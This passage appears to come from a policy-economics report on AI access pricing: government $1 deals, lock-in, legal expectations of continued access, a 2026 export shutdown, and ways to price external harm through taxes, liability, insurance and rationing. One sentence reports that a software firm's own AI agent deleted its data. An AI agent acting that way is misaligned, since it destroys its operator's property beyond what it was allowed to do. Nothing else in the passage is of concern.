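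A fairer test of lost leverage is whether suppliers charged dependent customers more than new ones. OpenAI originally offered ChatGPT for $1 only to federal agencies. When it later signed an agreement with California, it offered state and local agencies the same terms that federal agencies got on renewal, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California’s public servants*. Federal agencies that had used ChatGPT for a year therefore paid no more than newcomers. But Anthropic gives federal agencies a 40% discount on Claude and California a 50% discount, so federal agencies pay 20% more than California's state departments for the same tokens. The model predicts this difference, but California may simply have bargained better.

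One federal purchase looks more like lock-in. The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026) relays a report that the Department of Health and Human Services planned to award a contract for Claude without competition. The department may already depend on Claude, or it may have found that no other product met its needs. Anthropic also says weekly users of Claude for Government have increased about eightfold since February, so many more officials are now forming habits around it. The next test of lock-in will come when both agreements end, around the start of 2029.

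GSA instead presents the $1 deals as trials. Laura Stanton, who runs its purchasing service, says agencies wanted to try the technology "before committing to a lengthy acquisition", according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands OneGov Offerings With OpenAI’s ChatGPT*. A trial is useful only if the agency can end it easily. A contract clause that GSA drafted in early 2026 would help by requiring contractors to use open data formats, provide tools for exporting government data, and avoid proprietary technology that makes an agency dependent on them, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. An agency could then take its files to another supplier, but its staff would still have to learn the new product.

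### Whether a free first supply lowers later demand

The officials closest to the deals didn't predict that the price would last. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025, "I don’t think it’s going to be $1." He expected suppliers to base the next price on each agency's recorded use. The offers also had end dates, although Google's two extensions may have led some agencies to take such dates less seriously. Ordinary staff's expectations are unknown.

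People can also resent paying more even when they knew the low price was temporary. Psychologists call this anchoring, because people judge later prices against the first one. Development economists have tested for anchoring with health products, which charities often give away in poor countries.

The best-known test is Dupas (2014), *Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products*. In 2007 she gave 1,120 households in six areas of western Kenya vouchers for a new kind of antimalarial bed net, at random prices from zero to $3.80, about two days' pay for a farm labourer. Nearly everyone offered a free net took it, but only 7% of those offered one at $3.80 bought it. A year later she offered every household in four of the six areas a net for $2.30.

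About 14% of households first offered a price above $0.75 later bought a net at $2.30, and the share was about 7 percentage points higher among those first offered $0.75 or less. The difference is statistically significant only at the 10% level, so it is weak evidence that the subsidy raised later demand, but better evidence that the subsidy did not greatly reduce it. Most of the subsidised households already owned a net that would last another three or four years, so they had less reason to buy another.

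Dupas then used a statistical model to separate anchoring from learning. She estimated that a year's experience of the net raised demand as much as a 30% price cut would have, and found no sign of anchoring. Anchoring may have been less likely because the vouchers showed the full retail price next to the discount and neighbours paid different prices, so no single low price stood out as normal.

*Short-term Subsidies and Seller Type* (Fischer, Karlan and colleagues, 2019) reports a later trial in Uganda that found the opposite. Marketers visited 120 villages with three medicines: a familiar painkiller, a moderately well-known deworming drug with unpleasant side effects, and a largely unknown treatment for childhood diarrhoea. They gave the medicines away in half the villages and sold them in the others. Ten weeks later, an unrelated company offered the same medicines for sale. Purchases were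 5 to 12 percentage points lower where the first supply had been free.

J-PAL's *To Charge or Not to Charge*, which summarises an earlier version of the study, puts the fall at 11.6 points for the painkiller and 11.8 for the deworming drug. The fall for the diarrhoea treatment wasn't statistically significant. This fits the idea that learning can offset anchoring, because people already knew what the painkiller did but could discover that the new diarrhoea treatment worked. But Fischer and colleagues caution that the differences between the medicines could be due to chance. When they counted households they hadn't reached in the first round as non-buyers, the effect was significant only for the three medicines combined. Some households may also have liked the free medicine and bought more from a shop.

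Whether a company or a charity had given the medicine away made no difference to later purchases, although the researchers had expected people to treat a company's free samples as temporary and a charity's gifts as more likely to continue. If AI users react the same way, it would matter little whether free access comes from a developer seeking customers or from a public programme.

The bed net is probably the better comparison for an official who first used ChatGPT in 2025. The product was new to many staff, a year was long enough to learn what it could do, and GSA knew the list price, as the Kenyan households did. As chatbots become as familiar as painkillers, staff will learn less from a free year, and anchoring could matter more.

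Both comparisons are loose, though. The households spent their own money, while an official who enjoys using Claude doesn't pay the agency's bill. An increase from $1 to $864,000 is also far larger than any in the trials, and at that price an agency's budget will probably limit its use more than its sense of what is fair. A trial that gave some agencies a free year and others a half-price year, then charged them all the same price, would be much more informative.

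### What the law promises

Executive Order 14409 states that it creates no enforceable rights, so a trusted partner has no legal claim to remain on the list. Such disclaimers are standard, and the order would be a weak basis for a claim even without one, because an executive order is an instruction from the president to his own officials, and he or a successor can withdraw it at any time. Congress could create a right to access by statute but hasn't. A trusted partner does have a contract with the developer, but the developer would presumably argue that it can't perform a contract the government has forbidden. Anthropic's customers would have faced the same argument in June.

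A contract gives a stronger claim, but only for its term. OpenAI must honour its 50% discount until December 2028 but has promised nothing for 2029. Federal agencies are better protected than most buyers because, unlike their suppliers, they can normally end a contract for their own convenience.

Grants give recipients less assurance of continued access. American grant rules let an agency end an award early if it no longer serves the agency's priorities, provided the award's terms allow this. A grant of computing time may also come with conditions, such as Singapore's minimum-use rule.

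Some countries protect people who relied on what an official told them, even without a contract. English courts call this a legitimate expectation. In the Coughlan case of 1999, a health authority had promised severely disabled residents a home for life in a particular building, and the Court of Appeal stopped it from closing the building. The promise has to be clear, and the public interest can outweigh it. In a 1984 case, civil servants at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had a legitimate expectation that the government would consult them before changing their conditions of employment, but they lost on national security grounds. A government that withdrew a dangerous AI model could make the same argument.

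EU law has a similar principle. It requires precise assurances from an official with the authority to give them, and it doesn't protect a business that could have foreseen the change. German law also sometimes compensates people who relied on a lawful decision that the state later revoked. Canadian and Australian courts go less far. There, a promise may entitle someone to a hearing before the government breaks it, but it doesn't oblige the government to keep it.

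The United States has no general doctrine protecting an expectation that a government benefit will continue. In Board of Regents v. Roth (1972), a university chose not to rehire a teacher at the end of a one-year contract. The Supreme Court held that the constitution's guarantee of due process protects someone with a legitimate claim to a benefit, and that hoping to keep the benefit isn't enough. A laboratory with 12 months of free computing time is in much the same position as that teacher. Courts sometimes require an agency to consider how people have relied on a policy before ending it, but the agency only has to reconsider and explain its decision. Export controls are exempt from most review of this kind.

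India is more favourable to subsidy recipients. In 2020 its Supreme Court made the state of Jharkhand honour an electricity-duty rebate promised to businesses under its industrial policy. If IndiaAI approved a 40% subsidy for a start-up's project and withdrew it halfway through, the start-up would have a reasonable case. Its case would be much weaker if the government declined to subsidise its next project.

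In all of these countries, then, users' best protection is a clear promise with a date, since a vague assurance of continued support gives them little protection. Governments have good reason to give vague assurances, because these keep users content without legally binding the government.

### How other countries reacted to the June shutdown

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign users of Fable 5, according to Mondaq. Many of those users were paying the normal price, so the episode is better evidence of how people react to losing access than to losing a discount.

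European politicians responded within a day, and Euronews collected their statements in *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026). Al Carns, a British MP who had just resigned as armed forces minister, said that British researchers, companies and hospitals had been studying, testing or piloting the model, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 (*Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*). Geert Wilders, the leader of the Dutch far right, wrote that he wanted Fable 5 back, and in the same message called on the Netherlands to develop its own models faster.

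Many of the proposals involved public money. In France, Bruno Retailleau, a conservative presidential candidate, wanted to redirect government purchasing to domestic suppliers, and the far-right leader Jordan Bardella called for more support for Mistral, the leading French developer (Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5*). Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister, proposed a law favouring European technology and priority access to low-carbon electricity for European companies, according to *"Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*, a summary of a Politico report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

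In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, researchers disagree about how Europe should secure access to capable models. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin argues that Europe must develop and run its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe could match Mythos or Fable 5. He would secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres, backed by credible trade-policy threats. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns that companies may stop releasing open-weight models, so Europe would need several suppliers of its own.

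Röttger's proposal would leave Europe dependent but give it a legal claim to access, or at least a bargain. Signing a contract is faster than building a power station, but a treaty partner can still invoke national security. Rieck's proposal would remove the dependence if the European models were good enough for people to use. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says Mistral has fallen far behind in the past two years and that Europe lacks both large data centres and enough power generation.

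The effects of the shutdown are easy to overstate. The European Commission had presented its plans for technological sovereignty a week earlier, and Mistral was reportedly already in talks to raise €3 billion, so neither was a response to it. There appear to be no published figures on how many foreign firms added a supplier or moved to an open-weight model. The clearest evidence of commercial damage is the lawsuit by Legion, the legal technology company. Foreign companies kept seeking American models, as India's Data Ingenious did with Mythos 5.2.

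Foreign users may expect another shutdown and still prefer the American model. Suppose a company loses $10,000 for each day without it and puts the chance of another 19-day shutdown at one in five each year. Its expected loss is $38,000 a year. A contract with a second supplier would be worthwhile if it cost $20,000 a year and prevented most of that loss, but switching permanently to a weaker model would not be if it cost the company $100,000 a year in lost output. If the second supplier is also American, the contract protects the company against an order aimed at one developer, but not against an order that covers all American developers. An open-weight model on the company's own machines would protect it against both.

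The next interruption could also affect foreigners more. Mondaq reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy after the order to say it may collect data on customers' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can now tell foreign users from Americans, the government could cut off foreigners without angering American customers, and that would remove one of the main reasons to keep a shutdown short. The 19 days in June are therefore a poor guide to how long the next interruption would last for foreign users.

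### When a free research grant ends

Free grants of computing time are much shorter than the projects they support. A doctorate takes at least three years, while a NAIRR grant lasts up to 12 months and a grant on Britain's Baskerville supercomputer lasts three months. If renewals succeed at the same 58% rate as NAIRR's early requests, a student who gets the first year has about a one-in-three chance of getting renewals for both of the next two years. Established projects may do better, but a supervisor would be unwise to plan a thesis around a machine that the student will probably lose.

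The effect of losing compute time depends on what researchers can use instead. Canadian researchers can use spare capacity, and researchers in Singapore can use the money they budgeted for commercial clouds. Users of the resources that companies contribute to NAIRR have the least protection, because a company can pause its contribution even if the committee would renew the project.

A supplier can charge a federal agency much more once the agency depends on it, but most laboratories couldn't pay the higher price. A laboratory with a $50,000 computing budget that loses 100,000 free H100-hours can buy back only about 16,000 at $3.10 each, so it will drop experiments or study smaller models. A supplier that gives universities free computing time in the hope of future sales is therefore probably more interested in the students, who may later choose what their employers buy.

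The kind of access also affects what a researcher keeps after the grant ends. A researcher who used free GPU-hours to adapt an open-weight model can save the adapted model and run it on cheaper hardware, while one who received tokens for a closed model keeps only its answers. If the developer later withdraws the closed model, nobody can repeat the experiment, even with a new grant.

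## How the harm that deployment does can be left out of the price

A laboratory that loses its free GPU-hours bears the loss itself, but deploying a model can also harm or benefit people other than the user and supplier. The user and supplier can ignore these effects when they agree on a price, so the price may be too low if they leave out harm or too high if they leave out benefit.

### The efficient price of an hour

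The efficient access price is the cost of provision plus expected external harm minus external benefit. At that price, people buy an hour only if it is worth at least as much to them as it costs everyone else. Call the cost c, the subsidy s, the harm h and the benefit b. The efficient price is c + h − b and the user pays c − s, so access is under-priced by:

s + h − b

Suppose a GPU-hour costs $3 to provide and the state pays $1.20 of it, so the user pays $1.80. Each hour carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 million loss to others, which is an expected harm of $1. Each hour also gives others $2 of benefit, perhaps because the user publishes the results. The efficient price is the $3 cost plus the $1 harm minus the $2 benefit, which is $2, so access is under-priced by 20 cents. The state is right to subsidise this work, but it should pay $1 an hour instead of $1.20.

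If the benefit were $2.50, the efficient price would be $1.50, and the same user would be paying 30 cents too much. So a low price doesn't by itself show that someone has left out the harm.

A developer can argue that the price of its model should cover only the harm the model adds. If an attacker who lost access to the model would still succeed nine times in ten with a rival's, the model adds only a tenth of the harm. Anthropic defended Fable 5 with a similar argument. But if every developer reasons this way, none of them pays for the harm that their models together make easy.

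A single price also works badly when users differ greatly in risk. Suppose one user in 1,000 causes all the harm, at $1,000 an hour, so that the average across all users is still $1. If every user brings the same $2 benefit, the efficient price is $1 for the harmless users and $1,001 for the dangerous one. A uniform price of $2 overcharges each harmless user by $1 and undercharges the dangerous one by $999. Doubling the token price of GPT-6.2 Astra would add only $168 to the cost of the average break-in in the British tests, but it would double the bill of every hospital using the model.

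### A tax on use

The standard remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) defines as a charge per unit equal to the external cost of one more unit. The tax should leave out any harm the payer already bears. In that paper's model, firms that automate jobs reduce demand for every firm's products, because laid-off workers spend less. With five firms, each bears a fifth of the loss it causes, so the tax covers the other four fifths.

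A legislature or tax agency has to estimate the harm before it sets the tax rate. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) points out that companies and governments already know how to handle taxes, and the US Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority, while most other bills need more votes to overcome a filibuster. The revenue could also pay for AI oversight.

A tax works best when harm rises with something measurable. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. A kilowatt-hour puts the same strain on the grid whoever uses it. A tax on tokens would track harm less closely, because a defender and an attacker could use the same number of tokens to find a software flaw. A higher rate for models with strong cyber capabilities would be more precise, but it would still charge the defender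 and the attacker the same.

Companies may also move their computing to a country without the tax, or pass the cost on to customers. Some proposed taxes have a different purpose. Senator Bernie Sanders' bill would make large AI companies pay a one-time tax in shares to start a public wealth fund. That would redistribute gains from AI, but a developer couldn't reduce its payment by making its models safer.

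### Liability after the harm

Under liability law, a court estimates the harm after it has happened. Officials do not need to know the probability of an accident in advance, because a developer that expects to pay for accidents has reason to estimate it. This is a large advantage when the developer knows far more about its model than officials do.

Whether the price includes the cost of harm depends largely on the legal standard. Under negligence, a victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. A careful developer therefore pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, and their cost stays out of the price. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, for which American law already imposes strict liability.

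Without a subsidy, strict liability makes the price too high when a model also helps strangers. In the GPU-hour example, it would add the $1 of harm to the price but wouldn't subtract the $2 of benefit, so a user would pay $4 for an hour that should cost $2. Liability therefore works better alongside a subsidy for work that benefits many people, such as repairing widely used software.

Liability leaves out part of the harm when the loss is larger than the company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer expects to pay only $10 million, because a larger bill would bankrupt it. A precaution that costs $30 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year. It would save the developer only $5 million, so the developer has no financial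 reason to take it.

### Deposits

A developer or user pays a deposit in advance and gets it back if no harm occurs. American coal-mine operators must post a bond of this kind before they dig, and they recover it once they have restored the land. For AI, a regulator would have to set the amount and later decide whether the depositor had caused a loss.

Unlike a uniform tax, a deposit can cost dangerous users more than honest ones even if the regulator can't tell them apart beforehand. Suppose a company must deposit $100,000 for three months to use a restricted model and could otherwise earn 5% a year on the money. An honest company gives up $1,250 in interest. An attacker gives up the same interest and, with an even chance of being caught and forfeiting the deposit, expects to lose another $50,000.

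A $100,000 deposit won't stop an attacker who expects to steal a million dollars or who breaks into the account of a company that has paid. It also shuts out a rural hospital that can't spare the money. For a developer, the main problem, as with liability, is that a $1 billion deposit guarantees payment of only 1% of a $100 billion loss.

### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance makes an insurer estimate the harm and charge for it in advance. It could address developers' optimism as well as their limited funds. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks, and that a premium makes them pay a certain cost now in place of an uncertain one later. Insurers can also inspect their customers and press them to be more careful.

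*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that American nuclear insurers put considerable effort into pricing the risk of each reactor site. But their policies cap payouts, so they don't bear the largest losses. An insurer of frontier AI would also want a cap, and it would have much less evidence on which to base its prices.

Losses that happen together are especially hard to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. If the failures are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year and very rarely more than $130 million. If all the companies use one model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century. The average is the same, but the insurer needs $10 billion available at all times. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss,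 Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an executive at the broker Aon said the industry can absorb one $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error.

Insurers and customers would also have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over this. If an attacker uses a model to write one part of a program that shuts down a hospital, it isn't obvious how much of the loss the model caused.

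### The nuclear cap as a hidden subsidy

Congress faced many of these problems with nuclear power. Private insurers wouldn't cover the worst accidents in full, and utilities didn't want to build reactors without coverage. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators carry insurance and capped their liability.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains who pays for a nuclear accident in the United States. The plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million of harm to the public. The owners of all 95 large American reactors then pay up to about $158 million per reactor. Including the insurance and a 5% surcharge, the industry pays at most about $16.3 billion for one accident. Congress would have to decide whether anyone paid for harm above that cap. In return for the cap, operators accept all liability for nuclear damage and give up most legal defences after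 a severe release.

The cap is a hidden subsidy because operators don't pay to insure harm above it. If a reactor had a one-in-a-million chance each year of a $500 billion accident, the cap would leave about $484,000 of expected harm a year out of the price of its electricity. If the chance were one in 100,000, the figure would be $4.8 million.

Published estimates differ even more than that. *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1990) put the subsidy at $60 million per reactor a year before 1982 and $22 million after Congress raised the cap in 1988. Dubin and Rothwell inferred the likely distribution of losses from the premiums for the first $160 million of cover and the regulator's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* (2008) used engineering studies of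 accidents and estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor a year.

The lower figure is hard to reproduce. The Congressional Budget Office describes a $500 billion accident that happens three times in 100 million years, which averages only $15,000 a year. It also calculates that adding $6 million a year to a plant's insurance would raise the cost of its electricity by 1%. At that rate, even Dubin and Rothwell's $22 million would add only about 4%, ignoring inflation. The cap probably matters more to the people who would bear an uncovered loss than to the price of power.

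No American accident has yet exceeded the first layer. The largest, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in payments. But the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, reportedly did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The cap for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion, leaving nearly half of the damage for Congress to deal with. Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"* quotes a later article in which Rothwell concluded that the act had involved no direct subsidy. That conclusion is compatible with his earlier estimate, because a guarantee has value even in years when nobody claims on it.

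A cap can still be better than ordinary liability. In practice, the $10 billion developer in the earlier example can already pay no more than what it owns. If the law set the cap at $16 billion and made the developer insure up to it, victims could recover $6 billion more. Trout proposes capped, strict liability of this kind for AI developers. He thinks that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would mostly reduce how much developers do, without making them more careful.

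*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that private insurers should cover AI catastrophes first, then the AI industry, then the government, which could demand better security in return. Sharing losses across the industry would be harder for AI than for nuclear power, because there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. If five developers had to raise the same $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion. They might also be reluctant to guarantee a rival they considered reckless, although sharing its losses would give them a reason to report it.

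### Liability law in late 2026

The United States has no general federal statute on who pays for harm done by an AI model, so victims mostly rely on state negligence and product-liability law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously, but victims must still prove the rest of their case.

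Federal policy is unsettled. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is considering whether and how existing liability laws can hold such companies to account.

AI companies may also have less protection from liability than earlier internet companies. Section 230, a 1996 law, largely shields websites from being held liable for what their users post. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times, cites Moody's Analytics as saying the law may protect AI companies less because their models contribute to the content.

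The European Union has clearer rules for some victims. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product and gave member states until December 9, 2026 to apply it. People injured by a defective product don't have to prove that the maker was careless. But the directive covers only individuals' losses, so a company whose business stops after an AI-assisted attack needs another legal basis for a claim. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

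### What insurers cover

Most business insurance policies predate widespread use of AI and don't mention it. Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is "silent" in this way. The premium probably doesn't depend on how a customer uses AI, so careful customers help pay for careless customers' claims.

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, the broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a company's general liability policy. The second excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes injury and damage from products and completed work. Some insurers exclude more. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents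 Are the Decision-Makers* reports that Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to claims arising from any person's "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI.

Not every insurer will adopt the exclusions, and courts haven't yet tested them. The broker Marsh told leading insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to look for cover elsewhere. Cyber insurers often cover AI failures explicitly rather than exclude them, but with low limits. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million policy that pays $500,000 for an AI claim. Cyber policies also tend to be written for intrusions, so they may not pay when a company's own AI agent deletes its data, as happened to the software firm PocketOS in April.

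An insurance exclusion moves the cost of harm back to the business that uses AI, which gives that business more reason to be careful. If the business can't pay, the victim bears the cost. Exclusions therefore add the cost of harm to the price of using AI only for businesses with enough assets to pay for it.

Developers can't buy nearly enough insurance to cover a catastrophe. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, which is one two-thousandth of the $100 billion loss in the earlier example. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. If a government required developers to insure against catastrophe today, it would have to accept small policies, provide public cover, or stop them from operating.

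### When rationing beats a tax

Even a government that wants to limit harm doesn't know exactly how much users value access. It can set a price and let use vary, or fix the amount of use. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) works out which does better.

Whether a government should set a price or a fixed quantity depends on how quickly users' losses grow as they give up access and how quickly harm to others grows with use. If harm grows faster, a fixed quantity is better, because a small error in the amount of use can do a lot of harm. If users' losses grow faster, a price is better.

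Suppose users want 40 million hours of a model a month when there is no tax, and 1 million fewer for every dollar of tax per hour. After the government chooses its policy, demand turns out to be 4 million hours higher or lower than this, with equal probability. The 10-millionth hour does $30 of harm, so a tax of $30 per hour and a limit of 10 million hours a month look equally good in advance. The table shows how much each policy loses compared with the best choice in hindsight.

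| Rise in harm per hour for each extra million hours | Loss with a $30 tax | Loss with a limit of 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $8 million |
| $1 | $4 million | $4 million |
| $3 | $18 million | $2 million |

In the last row, demand is high and use under the tax reaches 14 million hours. The last of those hours does $42 of harm but is worth $30 to the user. The limit keeps use at 10 million hours, close to the ideal of 11 million.

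Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity is approximately:

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Here C″ is the slope of the marginal cost of giving up use, and σ² is the variance of that marginal cost. B″ is the slope of the marginal benefit of avoiding harm, and it is negative because the first hours a government cuts are the most harmful. In the last row, C″ is 1, B″ is −3 and σ² is 16, so Δ is −16 and the limit is better by $16 million.

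Weitzman's extreme example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight would be more efficient in theory, but it might attract too few aircraft, so ordering the flights is better.

A tax is more attractive when there are many independent users. If the hours were divided among ten groups and each group's value for an hour rose or fell by $4 independently of the others, the tax would beat a fixed limit for each group by $5.6 million, even in the steep case. These changes would largely cancel out, and the tax would let the groups that most needed the model use more of it. A government could get much of this advantage by fixing the total and letting users trade their shares, but some of the buyers might be dangerous.

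Nobody has measured these slopes for frontier models. Harm from cyberattacks may rise steeply once attackers find flaws faster than defenders can repair them. But if one leaked copy of a model can supply every criminal, most of the harm comes from the first leak, and limiting the number of later users achieves little.

*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extends the rule to places that harm one another and finds that each would apply it using its own benefits and costs. A country that ignores harm abroad, like the two exporting states in the earlier subsidy race, underestimates how steeply harm rises and is therefore more likely to choose a tax where a limit would be better.

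The 1974 result supports limits on how much access a government allows, but it doesn't determine who should get that access. The case for vetting users is that some pose much more risk than others. In a separate paper, *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, Weitzman found that prices are better than rationing at getting scarce goods to those who need them most when needs vary widely or incomes are fairly equal. Rural hospitals and large banks have unequal budgets, so his finding is another reason not to auction places on a list of trusted partners.

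### Charging for a catastrophe that hasn't happened

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out Weil's best-known proposal, which deals with losses too large for any company to pay.

Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes after which compensation would be impossible. He therefore proposes that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals the same danger.

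Suppose that each year a model has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and that the same precautions would make both less likely. The catastrophe's expected harm is $10 million a year. To charge for that harm through punitive damages for the smaller accident, a court would have to award $1 billion each time the accident happened.

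A developer could avoid the damages by preventing only the small accidents. Weil concedes this in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and wants the formula to give heavy weight to how much precautions against small accidents also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. If precautions reduced the risk of small accidents by 10% but the risk of a catastrophe by only 5%, the right award in the example would be $500 million. A court would have to estimate that relationship before any such catastrophe had happened.

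Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also objects that such damages may violate the constitutional guarantee of due process, that suitable small accidents may be hard to find, and that courts' estimates would vary widely. Trout adds that developers might consider it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety. Weil still considers liability the best central tool for governing AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he rejects the view of van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives.

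Trout would instead charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on its estimated risk, in return for government cover. He criticises the fees nuclear operators paid for government indemnity because the fees depended on a plant's maximum power and so didn't reward safer operation. The government would estimate an AI model's risk by surveying experts and paying them more for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted. In theory this rewards honesty, provided each expert expects most of the others to be honest. Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so the government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

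Experts who answer a survey honestly can still be wrong. If one expert puts the annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 and another at 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $10 million a year by the first estimate and $1 billion by the second. Every method of pricing catastrophe has this problem, and so does rationing, because a government needs the same information to choose the right limit. In Weitzman's formula, uncertainty about harm is no reason to choose pricing over rationing, or the reverse, unless it is correlated with uncertainty about users' costs.

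Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider delay instead. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, they find that gradual adoption is best when society can learn about a technology's dangers over time. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion a year if it is safe, but has a 10% chance of doing $200 billion of irreversible harm in its first year. If a year of testing would reveal the danger, waiting costs $9 billion in expected benefits and prevents $20 billion in expected harm. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above about 5%, so this decision also depends on a probability that nobody knows.

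Delay also has little value if people learn about harm mainly from real use. *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2025) finds that this generally favours faster adoption, especially when adoption can be reversed. A government could withdraw a hosted model that proved dangerous, as one did with Fable 5, but it couldn't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

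## Whether existing access terms charge for risk

Governments almost never charge a dangerous user more for access than a harmless one. They rely mostly on conditions, such as identity checks and bans on unlawful use, and leave courts to decide who pays if a user harms someone else. Under-pricing equals the subsidy plus the expected harm minus the benefit to others, so the price may still be right if that benefit is large.

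The table compares four kinds of arrangement. "General law" means the terms don't settle who pays, so a victim has to sue under ordinary rules such as negligence.

| Arrangement | Does the price vary with the user's risk? | Safety and security conditions | Who bears a loss to outsiders | Grounds for withdrawing access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public computing grants | No | Lawful use, export-control compliance, secure accounts; Isambard-AI adds a due-diligence check | Isambard-AI: the user's institution. US ACCESS network: general law | Breach of terms; on Isambard-AI, also a security risk to a third party; in Singapore, low use |
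| OneGov deals | No, though OpenAI gives no discount on its strongest cyber tools | Protection of government data; the supplier's own policies | General law | Expiry, breach, or the government's convenience |
| Trusted-partner access | No known charge for risk | Government framework unpublished; developers verify users | Executive order silent; framework unpublished | Framework unpublished; the Commerce Department can reimpose controls on Anthropic's models |
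| Chip licences | No; every Chinese buyer of an H200 faces the same 25% tariff | Chip testing, sales limits, checks by the buyer on its customers | General law; individual licences unpublished | Export rules let BIS suspend or revoke a licence without notice |

### Public computing

The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* for Isambard-AI deal most fully with harm to outsiders. The user's institution is responsible for everything done through its accounts, even by an intruder, and is liable if a project harms someone else. The university caps its own liability at £1,000 in most cases. A victim who never signed these terms could still sue the university, but the institution would have to cover the university's costs from the claim.

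Liability works like a charge that the institution pays only if harm occurs. Suppose a project uses 10,000 GPU-hours and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 million loss to others. The expected harm is $1,000, or 10 cents an hour. If victims could prove their case half the time, the institution would expect to pay 5 cents an hour, even though the hours are nominally free. The researcher who decides how carefully to run the job probably pays none of this personally, and no university could cover the losses from a catastrophe.

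The university also screens users, relying on the institution's answers to a due-diligence assessment. Users may send data only to and from locations approved in that assessment. The university can close an account that poses a security risk to a third party, even if the user has broken no other rule.

American terms put less weight on compensation. According to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, many NAIRR resources belong to ACCESS, a network of research computers. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bans unlawful use and requires users to report suspected security breaches immediately. Project leaders must vet everyone they add and check that no federal research-security ban applies to them. Project leaders and the computers' operators can suspend a user, but the policy has no rule on who compensates an outsider.

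Other programmes attach conditions that have little to do with harm. Users of the EU's AI Factories get free computing time. According to EuroHPC JU, they generally have to acknowledge it in publications, help publicise their work and submit a final report, although individual calls can add requirements. Singapore's supercomputing centre, NSCC, says it charges partly to encourage "responsible usage", but its penalties are for unused hours, and it charges teams doing dangerous work the standard rate.

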